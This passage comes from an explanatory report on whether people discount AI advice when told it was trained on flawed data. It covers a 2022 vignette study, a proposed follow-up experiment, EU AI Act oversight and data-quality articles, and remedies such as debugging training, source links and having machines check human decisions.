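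In Wolff's fourth study, people who found the advice more helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. This fits the idea that people judge each piece of advice separately, although they may have called the advice helpful because they had already followed it. If people do judge each piece separately, telling them about the training data may lower their opinion of the system without affecting whether they follow a recommendation that looks sensible.

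### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

The 2022 vignette would need only a few changes to test all of these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of seven versions and to one of the two verdicts.

| Version | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| A convict gives his own verdict | Baseline, probably with little effect |
| An algorithm modelled on convicts gives the verdict | Baseline, probably with a large effect |
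| A consultant surveys convicts and reports their majority verdict | If people follow the consultant, the adviser doesn't have to be a machine |
| A coin toss produces the verdict, and participants know this | Any effect would come from anchoring or from the wish for a way out |
| The algorithm, with a second mention that it learned only from convicts | A smaller effect would mean that some people had missed the source |
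| The same, plus a statement that its verdicts repeat convicts' mistakes | A further drop would mean that people hadn't applied the flaw to the advice |
| The algorithm, plus a statement that advice sways most people more than they realise | A smaller effect would mean that unawareness matters |

If the coin toss influenced people's decisions, the researchers could repeat that version with a stranger so much better qualified that the choice is easy. People would then have no dilemma to escape, so any remaining effect would suggest anchoring.

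To find out whether people follow the algorithm for good reasons, the researchers would also ask all participants beforehand how well various groups, including convicts, judge conflicts between friendship and duty. If participants are reasonable, the algorithm should mainly influence those who think convicts judge such conflicts well. If it influences everyone equally, people aren't using what they believe about the data.

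If answers varied as much as they did in 2022, the researchers would need about 370 people per verdict in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a statement had halved the algorithm's effect. That is about 5,200 people in total, and paying each of them $1.25, as the original participants were paid, would cost roughly $6,500.

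## What could make people take data quality into account?

People use AI advice more selectively when they can check individual answers against outside sources. Teaching people to find an AI system's mistakes did not help in a trial with 234 participants. Neither result comes from an experiment on training data, which is a good reason to use safeguards that still work when users ignore what they know about the data.

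### What the EU AI Act expects of users

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment and lending. Some of its rules are based on the assumption that people who know a system's weaknesses will take them into account when weighing its advice.

Article 13 requires providers, usually the developers, to supply clear instructions with a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 13*). Deployers must be able to interpret the output and "use it appropriately" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). The instructions have to include relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate" (SpringLex, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*).

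Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. In hiring, the deployer is normally the firm, so the information about the data could reach the purchasing department without reaching the recruiter.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The article mentions this tendency particularly for systems that give recommendations, as AI advisers do.

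Under these rules, knowledge of bad training data can change a hiring decision only if the developer discloses the problem, the firm passes it on, and the recruiter notices it, works out what it implies and discounts the advice. The 2022 studies and the experiment with the talking agent Floka found no sign that people complete those last three steps. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because participants in 2022 thought that advice swayed other people far more than themselves. Recruiters who know about the bias could likewise think it mainly affects their colleagues.

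For remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person missed 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would get past both. But both see the same output, and if it sways them in the same way, the second person will catch far fewer of the false matches that the first one missed.

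None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Articles 13 and 14 without changing their wording. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

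The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. The Act originally required firms to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Firms must now only take measures to support AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every firm and burdened smaller ones. The literacy duty already applies, but Articles 13 and 14 do not, so the Act doesn't yet require providers to supply the information about data that trained staff could use.

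### Better judgment or just less reliance

Remedies can reduce reliance on bad advice in two different ways. Suppose a recruiter disagrees with her software about 100 applicants, and the software is right about 60 of them (invented numbers).

| | Correct advice accepted (of 60) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 30 | 20 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Lower reliance | 18 | 12 | 18 + 28 = 46 |
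| Better discrimination | 40 | 10 | 40 + 30 = 70 |

If she relies on the software less, she accepts less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice, and makes more mistakes than before. If she instead gets better at telling good advice from bad, she follows the software as often as she used to, but when its advice is right.

Several results described earlier look like the middle row or worse. Telling people that an AI was right one time in five made them switch answers less often, but they didn't get more answers right. Graphic warnings about risk scores, combined with feedback and pay, made people resist the better advice most.

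But relying less on the advice is the right response if it is bad enough. If the software were right about only 20 of the 100 applicants, accepting half of its advice would give 50 right decisions (10 from accepting right advice and 40 from rejecting wrong advice), while accepting 30% would give 62 (6 + 56).

Data disclosures describe a whole system and seldom show which recommendations are wrong. Someone who learns that an algorithm imitates criminals can't pick out its bad verdicts, but can rely on it less than on an algorithm with good data. A remedy should therefore widen the gap between how much people rely on well-trained and badly trained systems, and making people warier of every AI adviser wouldn't do that.

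### Practice at finding an AI's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a form of training based on debugging, the programming practice of finding and fixing errors in code. The 234 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer. They judged two batches of ten reviews and earned £0.05 for each correct decision. The AI classified eight of the ten reviews in each batch correctly.

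Between the batches, 177 participants debugged the AI's work on eight more reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, said whether the AI's answer was right, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The researchers hoped that debugging would teach people when to trust the AI. The table shows the averages for those who did it.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
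|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Accepted the AI's correction when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants accepted fewer useful corrections from the AI and were no better at resisting wrong ones. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, relying on it less led them to give fewer correct answers.

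He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad first impression. In the group that debugged the worst examples first, acceptance of useful corrections fell from 43% to 29%. Those examples also made the AI look worse than it was, since it got about half of the debugging reviews wrong but only a fifth of the others. But participants don't seem to have simply adopted that error rate. Both before and after the debugging, they thought the AI was right about six times in ten, when it was actually right eight times in ten.

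Debugging may not have lowered reliance at all. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so people may have done worse in the second batch because they were tired. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant difference. The AI also gave only two wrong answers in each batch, so the measure of resistance to bad advice is based on very few decisions per person. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that debugging does harm, though it gives no reason to think that debugging helps.

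### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A recruiter who has already written down "the stranger" can at least tell when the algorithm changes her mind. This could help with influence that people don't notice, though she would still learn nothing about the training data.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by He and colleagues, found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. These are design features that make users think before they accept advice, such as requiring an initial decision. However, less overreliance doesn't prove that people have become better at telling good advice from bad, because someone who rejected all advice would also show no overreliance.

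Everyone in the debugging trial decided first, so that trial can't show whether this helps. Participants in the drone simulation also decided first but still changed about half of their correct answers when the robot disagreed, so deciding first evidently isn't enough.

The warnings about the risk tool COMPAS also did not change bail decisions, whether or not participants had decided before seeing the tool's prediction.

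### Something to check

People did distinguish better between correct and incorrect answers in an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect answers. Some answers included an explanation, and some included clickable links to sources.

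Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links made them rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately.

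Links to sources may work because people can use them to check the specific answer they were given. When people are told only that the training data is bad, they have to guess which answers it affected. But links are not always available or accurate. Kim and colleagues report that language models sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims.

An AI adviser could show users a few of the human judgments it learned from, much as Chen and Sundar showed people labelled faces. A recruiter who asks whether she may hire her friend can't check the answer by clicking on a link. But if those judgments looked sensible to her, she would have some reason to follow the advice, even from an algorithm modelled on criminals.

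### Digital and ethical literacy

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl proposed digital literacy as a remedy in 2022. None of the experiments described here tested it by comparing how people with and without digital literacy training respond to a disclosure about an AI's training data.

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. After a tutorial on data quality, people who saw data-quality scores mostly avoided bad systems. But everyone took the tutorial, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

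The debugging trial suggests that what people are taught about AI matters. People can learn that an AI makes mistakes without learning how those mistakes follow from its data. A course aimed at the 2022 problem would need to teach them that an algorithm that imitates someone's judgments also imitates their errors.

To test such a course, researchers could give it to a random half of participants and then give everyone advice from an algorithm modelled on either impartial advisers or criminals. The course works if it reduces the influence of the criminals' algorithm more than that of the impartial one. If it halved the influence of the criminals' algorithm and didn't change the other's, and answers varied as much as in 2022, the experiment would need about 5,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred people could easily miss a useful effect.

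The same team later added ethical literacy to its proposal, for people who welcome any way out of a dilemma. These people may need practice in thinking about what they owe to friends and to strangers.

Ethical literacy is still a proposal, and it might well reduce the influence of all moral advice, good and bad. That would be a defect for factual questions, but it is less obviously one for moral questions, because Uhl's main concern is that people remain responsible for their own decisions. Still, if ethical literacy leads people to ignore good advisers as well as bad ones, it hasn't taught them to take data quality into account.

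### Keeping badly trained systems out of use

Article 10 of the AI Act also places duties on developers, who must train high-risk systems on data that meet quality criteria. These include measures to find and correct biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. The 2026 amendments postponed this article to the same dates as Articles 13 and 14.

One reason to stop bad systems early is that a few specialists can examine the data once, with time and access that thousands of recruiters don't have. The experiments also suggest that data-quality information works better at this stage. Erlei and colleagues' participants used it very well when choosing between systems, and a firm's buyers face much the same choice. So it makes sense that information about training data goes to the firm under Article 13, provided the firm uses it to decide what to buy and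 doesn't just forward it to the recruiter.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's broader version of this idea. Institutions would have to justify and evaluate the AI systems they introduce, subject to democratic review and approval, instead of relying on individuals to oversee them. Human oversight can also make institutions complacent. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people treat it as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over it.

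Screening also has problems. Data can suit one population and not another, so approval in California wouldn't show that a risk score works in Wisconsin. Banning a flawed system can make decisions worse if the people who used it are less accurate without it, as laypeople probably would be without COMPAS. For moral advice, the examiners would also have to decide whose judgments count as good data.

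Screening under Article 10 would also miss a lot of moral advice because the article covers only high-risk systems. Someone who privately asks a chatbot whether to hire a friend is probably not using one.

### Letting the machine check the person

Another way to depend less on the user's vigilance is to have the person decide and the machine check. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested both this arrangement and the reverse in online experiments. People decided in much the same way whether a machine or another human checked their decisions. When people checked the machine's decisions, they took advantage of the bad ones instead of correcting them.

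The team therefore favours letting humans decide and using the machine to correct them. The second result differs from the failure in 2022, when participants had nothing to gain from following the algorithm. Teaching people to recognise a machine's bad decisions won't help if they are happy to profit from those decisions. The first result is more modest, since people who treat a machine's checks like a human's may still decide badly under both.

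Under this arrangement, the recruiter forms her own view without the algorithm's advice and needs to think again only when it objects. But she still has to judge the objections. Suppose she makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and the checker objects to 80% of her wrong decisions and 10% of her right ones:

objections = 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 17

If she gives in to every objection, she corrects 8 mistakes and makes 9 new ones, so she has 11 wrong decisions instead of 10. The check helps only if she can tell good objections from bad ones, though she now has to do that for 17 decisions instead of all 100.

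Bad training data would make the checker's objections worse, and people might give in to them anyway, as many apparently did in 2022 when the algorithm modelled on criminals advised against favouring the friend. Giving the checker the power to block decisions would remove the last safeguard and would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that people can override a high-risk system's output.
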